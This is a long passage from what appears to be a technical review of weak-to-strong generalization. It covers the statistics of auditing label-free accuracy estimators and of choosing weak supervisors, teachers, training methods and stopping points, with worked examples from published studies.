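The auditor can resample the test items, the runs or both. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared these options on automatic scores of text summaries. They split the systems and documents into halves, computed a 95% interval on one half and checked how often it contained the correlation measured on the other. When they resampled only the documents, the interval contained that correlation just 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the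 dataset. Resampling both systems and documents raised this to between 82% and 98%. An audit that resamples only test items therefore measures how stable ρ is for the audited runs, but gives little evidence about the next set of runs.

Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, as do questions about the same passage. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring such correlations makes intervals too narrow and recommends resampling by group. In weak-to-strong training, this means drawing whole runs with all their checkpoints. If the runs share only three supervisors, there are only three groups at that level, and no resampling scheme can reveal much about results with a fourth.

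Properly computed confidence intervals are often wide. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) give an example with 16 summarization systems and 100 human-rated summaries per system, where the 95% interval for a common automatic score ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

Two estimators in the same audit are compared against the same true accuracies, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference between them. Jung and Lease test the difference directly, using each estimator's correlation with the true scores and the correlation between the two estimators. In their example with 120 candidates, the estimators correlate with the true scores at 0.73 and 0.61, and with each other at 0.66. The difference is significant (test statistic 2.38, p = 0.02). With the same correlations but ten candidates, the statistic would be about 0.58, far from significant.

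That formula assumes normally distributed scores, but the permutation test in the 2021 paper by Deutsch and colleagues does not. The test puts the two estimators on a common scale, then randomly swaps their scores many times and counts how often the difference in correlation is larger than the one observed. For average confidence or agreement, the auditor can swap the scores item by item. The entropy of the average prediction has no separate value for each item, so the auditor would have to swap the scores of whole candidates.

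### Why a narrow spread lowers the correlation

Suppose each estimate is the true accuracy plus an error unrelated to accuracy. Write s for the standard deviation of the true accuracies across candidates and n for the standard deviation of the errors (here n stands for noise, not for the number of candidates). An error common to all candidates adds nothing to n. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(s² + n²), and their correlation with the true accuracies is

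correlation = s / √(s² + n²)

In the table, n stays at 2 points while the spread of the candidates changes. The last two columns give the average regret in pools of ten, assuming that accuracies and errors are normally distributed.

| Spread s (points) | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Regret using the estimator | Regret of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.8 | 4.6 |
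| 2 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The estimator is equally precise in every row, but its correlation with accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.24. Regret stays below one point throughout, because a wrong choice among similar runs loses little accuracy. However, the estimator's advantage over a random pick shrinks from about seven points in the widest pool to only 0.2 points in the narrowest.

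An auditor can raise ρ by adding a few bad runs to the pool, and values of ρ from pools with different spreads of true accuracy are not comparable. An audit should therefore report that spread next to ρ.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, found that estimated rankings were less reliable when the true accuracies were closer together. They ranked domains by a classifier's accuracy on each, rather than ranking classifiers, and used a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers were wrong. On tweets from 15 US cities, the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best error predictor had an average rank correlation (ρ) of 0.64. On Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, the standard deviation was 1.5 points and the best average ρ was 0.39. When the researchers artificially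 widened the accuracy differences, ρ rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

For one error predictor, the language model LLaMa-3.1-8B, the formula accounts for the whole difference in average ρ between the datasets. Its average ρ was 0.63 on the tweets and 0.39 on the reviews, and both values imply an error of about 3.5 points. But for a predictor based on another language model, Gemma-3-12B, average ρ fell from 0.64 to roughly zero, much further than the narrower spread would explain. A simple linear predictor even did better on the reviews than on the tweets, so the datasets clearly differed in more than spread.

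Deutsch and colleagues' 2022 paper deals with the same problem by looking only at pairs of summarization systems with similar scores. It examines ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Researchers often use ROUGE to show that a new system beats the previous best, typically by about 0.5 points. Among pairs less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human ratings, though the correlation was much higher when systems far apart in quality were included.

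An auditor of weak-to-strong runs could report pairwise accuracy separately for pairs whose estimates differ by less than one point, by one to three points, and so on. A developer can see the gap between two estimates without labels, and could use these figures to judge how large the gap should be before trusting the order.

Averaging regret over tasks can mislead an auditor, because losing two points is serious if the runs span six points but minor if they span 40. Dividing regret by the full range of accuracies corrects for this, but one failed run can distort the result. If seven runs score from 70% to 76% and the estimator picks one at 74%, the regret is two points, or a third of the range. Adding a failed run at 40% reduces that fraction to about a twentieth, although the choice is no better. Kwon and colleagues therefore compute the range without unusually low accuracies, using the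 standard box-plot rule that excludes values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile. In the example, this rule excludes the failed run, so the regret is again a third of the range.

### Measuring the noise between runs

The spread of the candidates' scores matters only relative to the noise. Heineman and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio for language-model benchmarks. The signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average.

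They tested the ratio in an experiment that used smaller models to predict the order of larger ones, with 25 collections of text. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted pairwise accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise predicted it alone.

A model's accuracy can vary between checkpoints by as much as the difference a developer wants to detect. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of billion-parameter models varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Two runs one point apart could easily swap places depending on which checkpoints the auditor compared. Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average over 30 benchmarks.

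Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models with different seeds and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between seeds (R² of 0.82) and between data orders (R² of 0.86). A developer with only one run can therefore roughly estimate the seed noise from that run's last checkpoints. This estimate is less reliable in weak-to-strong training, where accuracy may rise and then fall within a single pass through the data, so differences between late checkpoints can be real changes in accuracy.

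Fregonara and colleagues compared the order of architectures after tuning on a validation set with the order after tuning on the test set. The orders were identical on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbors swapped places. These swaps mean almost nothing, because the gaps were much smaller than the variation between repeats. The pair on MRPC were 0.30 points apart, while accuracy varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 1.34 points. The pair on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, were 0.14 points apart, with a standard deviation of 0.88.

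Even averages over 30 repeats are not enough to tell which of the MRPC pair is more accurate. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is 1.34 × √(2/30), or about 0.35 points, which is larger than the gap. An estimator that reverses the order of these two therefore can't be shown to be wrong. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each architecture would need about 160 repeats.

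### Noise in the held-back labels

The true order of the candidates is itself an estimate, because the auditor measures accuracy on a limited number of items. Suppose two students answer 1,000 yes/no items and disagree on 100 of them. On each of those 100 items, exactly one student is right. If the first student is right on 55 and the second on 45, their accuracies differ by one point. Write d for the share of items on which they disagree, g for the gap and N for the number of items. The standard error of the gap is

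√((d − g²) / N) = √((0.10 − 0.0001) / 1,000) ≈ 0.01

or one point. If the real gap is also one point, the measured order is right about 84% of the time. With 4,000 items, it would be right about 98% of the time.

Testing both students on the same items makes the comparison much more precise. If both are about 75% accurate and the auditor instead tests them on separate samples of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy nearly doubles, to 1.9 points.

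This noise limits how well an estimator can score. In a pool made up of such pairs, an estimator that ranked every pair correctly would agree with the measured order only 84% of the time, giving a τ of 0.68. An estimator that ranked 80% of the pairs correctly would agree with the measured order on about 70%. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022 for human ratings of summaries. When they ranked the same systems twice using different random samples of the rated documents, the two rankings reached a τ of at most 0.8 to 0.85.

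The limit applies when the estimator's errors are unrelated to chance differences in how the students do on the test sample. If the auditor computes the scores on the same 1,000 items, an estimator may partly track which student happened to do better on them, and so agree with the measured order more often than it would on new items. Computing the scores on other unlabeled items avoids this. Unlabeled items are usually plentiful, so the auditor can also use many more of them to reduce the noise in the estimates. Deutsch and colleagues scored summaries of all 11,490 test documents instead of only the 100 with human ratings. The intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other.

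Measured regret also tends to be too high, because the run with the highest measured accuracy has usually been lucky. If 20 runs have the same real accuracy and each pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 items, the best run will appear about 1.3 points better than average. Any estimator unrelated to that luck will have an average measured regret of 1.3 points, although its real regret is zero. The auditor can correct for this by finding the best run on one half of the labeled items and measuring regret on the other half.

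Label noise can also change how an estimator is judged. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, the retrieval study described in the previous section, 20 of the 27 disagreements between the language model's labels and the reference labels were within the noise. (The study's counts for the four datasets add up to 29 disagreements, not 27.) To measure this noise, the authors resampled the search queries 10,000 times and ranked the systems by the reference labels each time. They called a pair uncertain if the system that usually lost came out ahead in more than 5% of the samples. The authors conclude that 97% of the 220 orderings hold after allowing for this noise.

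The study attributes such disagreements to noise, which is generous. If the reference labels favor one system in 94% of the samples and the language model's labels favor the other, the language model's labels are probably wrong. A stricter test would add up the probabilities that the reference order is wrong for each pair. If there were 40 uncertain pairs and each had a 20% chance of being in the wrong order, even a perfect ranking would disagree with the reference order on about eight of them. Well over eight disagreements would be evidence of real errors.

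### Small weak-to-strong gaps

Many weak-to-strong studies report PGR instead of accuracy, which makes noise look larger when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Write G for that gap. If the measured accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model each have an independent standard error of one point, the standard error of PGR is approximately

(1/G) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

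with G in points. When PGR is 0.5 and the gap is 20 points, this is about 0.06. When the gap is 4 points, it is about 0.31, so a student with a measured PGR of 0.5 could easily have a real PGR of 0.2 or 0.8.

Small gaps between the supervisor and the ceiling also exaggerate differences in PGR between students. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when it is 4 points. This does not affect the ranking on one task with one supervisor and one ceiling. But if a developer compares methods by their average PGR over several datasets, the datasets with the smallest gaps influence the average most, and their PGR values are also the noisiest.

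Some gaps are small because the task is too hard even for the ceiling model. In one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the ceiling model's accuracy on the math test GSM8K is 12.6%, so the gap cannot be larger than 12.6 points.

The same paper treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. PGR then ranks the students in reverse order. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 76%, a student at 79% has a PGR of −0.5 and a student at 77% has a PGR of 0.5. Noise alone can make the supervisor appear to outperform the ceiling. If the ceiling's real lead is one point and the standard error of the measured lead is also one point, the measured lead is negative about 16% of the time.

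## Can label-free measures pick the best weak supervisor?

A developer may have one strong student to train and several weak supervisors to choose from, such as small models of different sizes. The most accurate supervisor does not always produce the most accurate student. Two studies of weak-to-strong training tested other ways to choose, keeping the student fixed and changing only the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure how much the trained student's predictions differ from its supervisor's. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the internal activations of the two models. Both approaches ranked the supervisors roughly correctly, but each study made some use of true labels.

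### Errors that a student inherits

A student can learn a consistent bias in its supervisor's labels, such as the preference for longer replies described earlier, but it can't learn to predict random mistakes. A supervisor with a small consistent bias may therefore produce a worse student than a less accurate supervisor with large random mistakes.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for a simple kind of student. The student predicts a number, and training changes only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can express with this representation, and filters out the rest. In terms of mean squared error,

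student error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error that the student would have after training on true labels. A is the same for every supervisor, so the best supervisor is the one with the smallest inherited error. Here are three supervisors of a student for which A is zero:

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Supervisor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 10 | 6 | 20 |
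| Part filtered out | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Part inherited (student error) | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Supervisor 2 is the most accurate, but supervisor 1 produces the best student.

Li and Cai construct a case in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of either 3 or 6, depending on which errors the student can express. They also simulate a set of supervisors and compare each one's accuracy with its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured. These are artificial examples, and the paper does not establish how large the problem is with real models.

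### Misfit and the projection argument

Charikar and colleagues call the mean squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the misfit. They prove that, under certain conditions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The proof is geometric.

1. Represent each model by a point, so that the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the models' predictions. The true answers are also a point.
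2. The functions that the student could learn form a region. Training on weak labels finds the point in this region that is closest to the supervisor.
3. Assume that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that the true answers lie inside it.
4. Draw lines from the student to the supervisor and to the true answers. The angle between them must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the true answers would also bring it closer to the supervisor, so the student would not be the closest point.
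5. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true answers is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. This is the inequality above.

If the student can learn any linear function of its representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the two sides are equal. In the table, the misfits are the filtered parts (8, 1 and 12), and subtracting them from the supervisor errors gives the student errors.

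This suggests choosing a supervisor by training a student on each one's labels and keeping the student for which supervisor error minus misfit is smallest. The rule is only partly label-free, because misfit can be computed from unlabeled items but supervisor error requires true labels. Misfit alone would rank the students by how much they improve on their supervisors. In the table, supervisor 3 would come first under that ranking, even though its student is the worst.

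A developer with true labels for a test set could also use them to measure every student's error directly, which would be more reliable than the rule. The rule therefore saves labels mainly when the supervisors' errors are already known, for example from tests done when they were trained.

### The rule on three molecular datasets

Charikar and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules. The eight supervisors were 2-layer models that differed in their hidden size, the number of values they use to represent each part of the input. On the Lipop dataset, the averages over three ways of splitting the data were:

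| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule picked the best student. It put only three pairs in the wrong order, and the true errors in each of those pairs differed by less than 0.014, which is small compared with the variation between splits.

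The paper reports no rank correlations, so the next table gives correlations calculated from its published averages. It also gives the selection regret, defined here as the chosen student's error minus the lowest error in the pool, and shows how well a developer would do by preferring larger supervisors.

| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, misfit rule | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| τ, misfit rule | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
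| ρ, larger supervisor first | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Regret, misfit rule | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Regret, largest supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Regret, random pick | 0.08 | 0.66 | 2.67 |

On ESOL, the rule again ranked the best student's supervisor first, but some of its other rankings were far off. It ranked the supervisor of size 24 last, although that supervisor's student was the fourth best. On FreeSolv, the rule chose the supervisor of size 32, whose student had an error of 5.00. The best student, with an error of 3.84, came from the supervisor of size 64.

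Ranking the students by supervisor size, largest first, requires no labels and worked better than the misfit rule on two of the three datasets. Size probably worked well because the eight supervisors had the same depth and amount of pretraining. It would be a worse guide if those differed too.

Four of the eight values on ESOL were negative, and the lowest was −0.89. A squared error cannot be negative, so the assumptions behind the bound must have failed. Charikar and colleagues extend their theorem to students that cannot express the true answers exactly and that learn from a limited number of weak labels. Both limitations add error terms to the bound, and they conclude that these terms were not negligible here.

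The rule can predict a negative error. Suppose a supervisor's labels are all correct, but the student can't fit them exactly and has an error of 0.5. The misfit is then also 0.5, so the rule predicts an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is 1 too low. For a linear student, the same algebra shows that every prediction is too low by 2A plus a second term. The 2A is the same for all supervisors, so it doesn't affect their order. The second term can change the order because it depends on how each supervisor's errors relate to the part of the true answers that the student can't express. On ESOL, the predictions were too low by amounts ranging from 1.1 to 3.4, but the order was still partly right.

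A large misfit can be a bad sign. In simulations, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models so that the one with the better representation supervised the other. Misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the smaller network had then learned the better representation. Misfit alone does not show which of these situations applies, and Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data cannot always determine this.

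### Misfit in classification

The original theorem covers only squared error, but most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. In this version, misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

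This divergence depends on which set of probabilities comes first. Standard training puts the supervisor's first, but the theorem requires the student's to come first. The theorem also requires the student to use a weighted average of several classifiers on top of its representation. With k classifiers, the bound includes an extra error proportional to 1/√k.

The theorem guarantees a lower loss but not a higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no items and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy is 0.76. A student that gives the same answers with a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, but its accuracy is still 70%. A supervisor could therefore rank highly because its student is better calibrated, even if the student corrects none of the supervisor's mistakes.

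In their language experiments, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to supervise three larger models from the same family on four tasks. The larger students had more misfit and lower test loss. But the gains were smaller than the misfit, at least partly because the students could not express the true answers exactly. When the researchers replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, which the students could express, the gains were closer to the misfit. These experiments varied the student and kept the supervisor fixed, so they do not test whether the extended bound can rank supervisors.

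### Comparing representations before training

A developer can compute misfit only after training a student on each supervisor's labels. The measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* requires only the two pretrained models and some unlabeled items, so a developer can use it before any weak-to-strong training. It estimates how much the student can learn of what the supervisor cannot.

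For each model, the calculation starts with a table K of similarities between items. Each entry is the inner product of the model's activations on two items, after removing the activations' less important components. With n items, the model's matrix is

P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting weak patterns. Multiplying a list of labels by P keeps the patterns that the model can fit easily and shrinks the others. A pattern with strength λ in K/n is multiplied by λ/(λ + β). If β is 0.1, a pattern with strength 0.9 keeps 90% of its size and one with strength 0.01 keeps only 9%.

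Write P_w for the supervisor's matrix and P_s for the student's. I − P_w extracts the part of the labels that the supervisor cannot fit, which becomes its error. Multiplying by P_s then keeps the part of that error that the student can fit and will therefore inherit. The measure is

‖P_s(I − P_w)‖

which is the largest factor by which this combined operation can stretch any list of labels. A smaller value should mean a better student.

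The paper illustrates this with a supervisor whose representation mixes the true answer with noise. In one version, the supervisor's squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 is in a direction the student can express and 0.24 is noise. The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, yet its error on new items is only 0.16. Misfit would be nearly zero on the training items, so a developer who uses it should calculate it on new ones.

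Taking the largest factor makes the measure independent of the true labels, but it also discards information about the task. Suppose one supervisor is good at judging the sentiment of a set of reviews and another is good at judging their grammar. Each gets a single score for those reviews, whichever task the student has to learn, so the measure can rank the supervisors correctly for one task and wrongly for the other.

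Three experiments tested the measure, each with one student:

- In the first, 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT on the same three molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues used. The supervisors came in three sizes, with between 1 and 50 passes of pretraining.
- In the second, 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, on two datasets of moral judgments. Training changed only a linear classifier on top of the representation.
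- In the third, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Training changed the whole student, so the theory did not strictly apply.

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error on all eight datasets. It also ranked supervisors well in cases where their size did not. Some small transformers with long pretraining produced better students than larger transformers with less pretraining. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the number of activations was only weakly related to the student's error, but the measure still correlated strongly with that error.

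These pools were probably easier to rank than many that a developer would face. The 150 transformers include some with only one pass of pretraining, and this wide range of quality raises ρ. The paper compares the measure with model size and representation dimension, but the supervisors' accuracy would have been a more demanding baseline.

#### Settings chosen with true labels

The measure has four adjustable settings: a β and a threshold for which components to keep, for each of the two models. The first experiment used the same settings for all three datasets, and the second used one set for both of its datasets. In the third, the researchers tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the one with the best correlation, which they could identify only by using the students' true errors.

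In the paper's third experiment, even the worst of the 98 combinations had a ρ of about 0.6 on each dataset. Tuning therefore made the results look better, but it did not create the correlation.

A ρ of 0.6 would still be useful. If scores and accuracies were normally distributed, the scores would put about 71% of pairs in the right order, and picking the top-scoring of 28 supervisors would result in around 40% of the regret of a random pick, on average.

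Even 0.6 may be too high to expect on a new task. The researchers represented each language model by its activations in every layer because using only the last layer gave worse results in this experiment. That choice also depended on the true errors, and the range of settings may have too.

### Choosing a teacher in ordinary distillation

Research on distillation, in which a student learns from a usually more capable teacher, also shows that the most accurate teacher is often not the best one. These results are only indirect evidence about weak supervisors.

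Gosal, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *How to Choose Your Teacher for Fine Grained Image Recognition*, trained students with eight teachers on eight image datasets. The students learned from true labels as well as from the teachers. The researchers ranked the teachers by the ratio of each teacher's highest raw class score to its second highest. A teacher with a high ratio strongly favors one class, so its outputs contain less information about which classes look alike.

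The rank correlation with student accuracy had an average absolute value of 0.63 for this ratio and 0.52 for the teacher's accuracy. Ignoring the sign of each correlation makes both criteria look more useful than they are. With eight teachers, even a random score would average about 0.3. But the choice of teacher had large effects. For one small student, choosing teachers by the ratio gave an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 74.1% when choosing by teacher accuracy.

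Gosal and colleagues' ratio depends only on the teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, instead use a measure that depends on the student too. They had 11 language models write out solutions to 5,000 math problems, then trained five students on each teacher's solutions. For every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution, they calculated two quantities from the untrained student's predictions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and rank is its position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted by probability. The measure is

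rank-surprisal ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

A lower ratio should mean a more useful teacher. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, so the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.001 and rank 60 has a ratio of 8.7, and is probably too unfamiliar. A token with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 0.9. The student would not usually write it, but it is one of the most likely alternatives.

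The ratio's rank correlation with the trained students' performance averaged 0.86, compared with 0.23 for the teacher's own performance and 0.01 for the teacher's size. For example, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1% on the math tests, but the smallest student reached 29.6% after training on its solutions. The same student reached 34.2% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that scored 82.5%.

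The ratio's average correlation also depends on the cap on the rank, which is set at 100. It falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and is 0.82 with a cap of 500. A developer without results from trained students would not know which cap to use.

Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among six of the teachers, based on only 200 solutions from each. The teacher they picked was the best one for three of the five students and fell 1.4 and 1.8 points short of the best for the other two. The average regret was 0.6 points, compared with about 4 points for a random pick. However, the ratio led them to the same teacher for all five students, and that teacher also had the highest score itself. Choosing by teacher performance would therefore have had the same regret, despite its much lower correlation in the full pool.

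## Can label-free scores pick the training method, the hyperparameters and the stopping point?

After choosing a weak supervisor, a developer still has to choose a loss, how strictly to filter the weak labels, how fast to train the student and when to stop. No published weak-to-strong study appears to report a rank correlation (ρ or τ) between a label-free score and true accuracy across any of these choices, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies compared weak labels with true labels as a guide to stopping, and others published accuracies that can be used to check simple selection rules.

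### How published studies chose their settings

Most researchers used true labels for some choices and fixed the rest in advance. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop their language runs, and true labels to develop their methods. On the other tasks, they fixed the length of training at five passes through the data for chess puzzles and one for chat preferences.

A single method can involve many choices. The confidence loss, for example, trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own yes/no answer. Over the first 20% of training, the weight on the student's own answer rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The method sets the cut-off between yes and no so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. This suits the researchers' data because they had balanced the classes, which requires true labels. For unbalanced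 tasks, they suggest estimating the class shares from the weak model's predictions.

They also used true labels to discard methods. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights over training, and a loss designed for noisy labels did not help. A developer without true labels could not have ruled out methods this way.

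Later studies made these choices in different ways:

- The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It stopped training by the students' AUC on held-out weak labels, and compared training methods using true test labels.
- Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the default hyperparameters from the code that OpenAI released with the original study. They kept the settings of their own method the same in every experiment, but part of that method learns from true labels for a different task.
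- Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, combined up to five weak models into one supervisor. They chose the number of models with a validation set that resembled the training data.
- Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, compared several thresholds for filtering weak labels by the students' accuracy on the test set.

| Study | Choice | Basis for the choice |
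|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Stopping point, language tasks | Held-out weak labels |
| Burns and colleagues | Stopping point, chess and chat preferences | Fixed number of passes |
| Burns and colleagues | Methods and their hyperparameters | True labels |
| EleutherAI | Stopping point | Held-out weak labels |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Hyperparameters | Defaults and fixed values |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Number of weak models | Labeled validation set |
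| Shi and colleagues | Filtering threshold | True test labels |
| Wen and colleagues | Methods, hyperparameters and seeds | PGR from a grader with the true labels |

Agrawal and colleagues' approach may be realistic for tasks that people can only partly label. In some of their experiments, the labeled questions were easy and the test questions were hard, as when a developer has answers only to the questions that people can solve. The combined supervisor raised the student's accuracy on hard questions by 1.3 points on ARC, a set of science questions, and by 2.4 points on QuaRTz, which tests reasoning about cause and effect. But the researchers did not compare the number of models that worked best on easy questions with the number that would have worked best on hard ones.

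### What a developer loses by stopping with weak labels

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared three checkpoints from each run: the last one, the one with the highest accuracy on weak labels, and the one with the highest accuracy on true test labels. Choosing with true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, and about 10 points higher than choosing with weak labels. Choosing with weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the possible gain. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 accuracy points apart, the 10-point difference in PGR between choosing with true labels and choosing with weak labels equals two points of accuracy.

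The real loss is probably a little smaller, since the researchers acknowledge that noise may make their best accuracies slightly too high.

On chat preferences, choosing the checkpoint with true labels raised PGR by about 5 points over using the last checkpoint. That is a large improvement, since plain training typically recovered only 10% of the gap on this task. The study did not report results for choosing the checkpoint with weak labels on this task.

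Burns and colleagues report weak-label agreement for different student sizes and losses, but not how it changes during training. The stopping results give some indication. Choosing a checkpoint with weak labels means choosing by agreement, and this beat keeping the last checkpoint, so agreement must often have peaked before the end of training. It did worse than choosing by true accuracy, so agreement and true accuracy must often have peaked at different checkpoints.

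Two kinds of overfitting could explain this. Memorizing individual training labels lowers agreement on new items, and the developer can detect that drop. Learning the supervisor's systematic errors raises agreement, so the developer stops training too late.

The drop in PGR from stopping with weak labels instead of true labels also depends on the training method. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, weak-label stopping lowered PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. If a developer stops both kinds of run with weak labels, around 10 points of the confidence loss's advantage may exist only because the stopping rule lowers PGR more with plain training.

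EleutherAI chose checkpoints by AUC instead of accuracy, although AUC's advantages with noisy labels are not guaranteed when errors depend on the item, as a weak model's do. The students outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement, so the rule at least avoided disastrous checkpoints. Without a comparison with stopping by true labels, we cannot tell how much accuracy the rule lost, or whether AUC worked better than plain agreement would have.

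#### Evidence from ordinary noisy labels

The success of noisy-label stopping on ordinary image tasks, described earlier, may not carry over to weak-to-strong training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) suggests that the choice of checkpoint can matter little when the noise is random. In one experiment, the training set had 5,600 correctly labeled images of cats and dogs, and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. The larger and deeper networks reached their best test performance after they had memorized the random labels, so stopping early brought no visible benefit. Almost any rule that stops late enough would appear to work on such runs.

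The amount of training data also matters in synthetic weak-to-strong experiments. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a weak model with 85.1% test accuracy labeled the training data for a larger network. With only 75 training examples, the larger network fitted all the weak labels but was about as accurate as the weak model on new data. With more examples, it could also fit the weak labels and still outperform the weak model. A perfect fit to the training labels therefore does not show whether a checkpoint is good.

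Some stopping rules don't need a validation set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) counts the training items whose predicted class changes from one pass to the next. The rule relies on predictions becoming less stable when a network starts to fit wrong labels. In weak-to-strong training, accuracy can start falling within the first pass, so a developer would have to compare predictions more often, perhaps every few hundred steps. The rule might miss systematic errors, since a student could learn a preference for longer replies without its predictions becoming unstable.

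### The best method changes with the task

Early results suggest that a developer could choose badly by reusing the method that worked best on earlier tasks with true labels instead of ranking methods on each new task. Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks with the confidence loss. On chess, they did best by training a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous one's labels, but this brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on chat preferences. For chat preferences, the best method was to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels.

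Lang, Huang and Li give a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen-14B with six existing methods on three yes/no tasks: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the accuracies were:

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
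| Product loss | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
| Adaptive loss | 74.0 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Reverse KL loss | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 80.0 | 65.8 | 72.0 |
| *Weak supervisor* | *64.7* | *64.9* | *67.2* |

The confidence loss came first on SciQ. If a developer had then used it on BoolQ, the student would have been 4.1 points less accurate than the best of the six and 2.7 points less accurate than its own supervisor. A random pick would have been 2.3 points less accurate than the best, on average.

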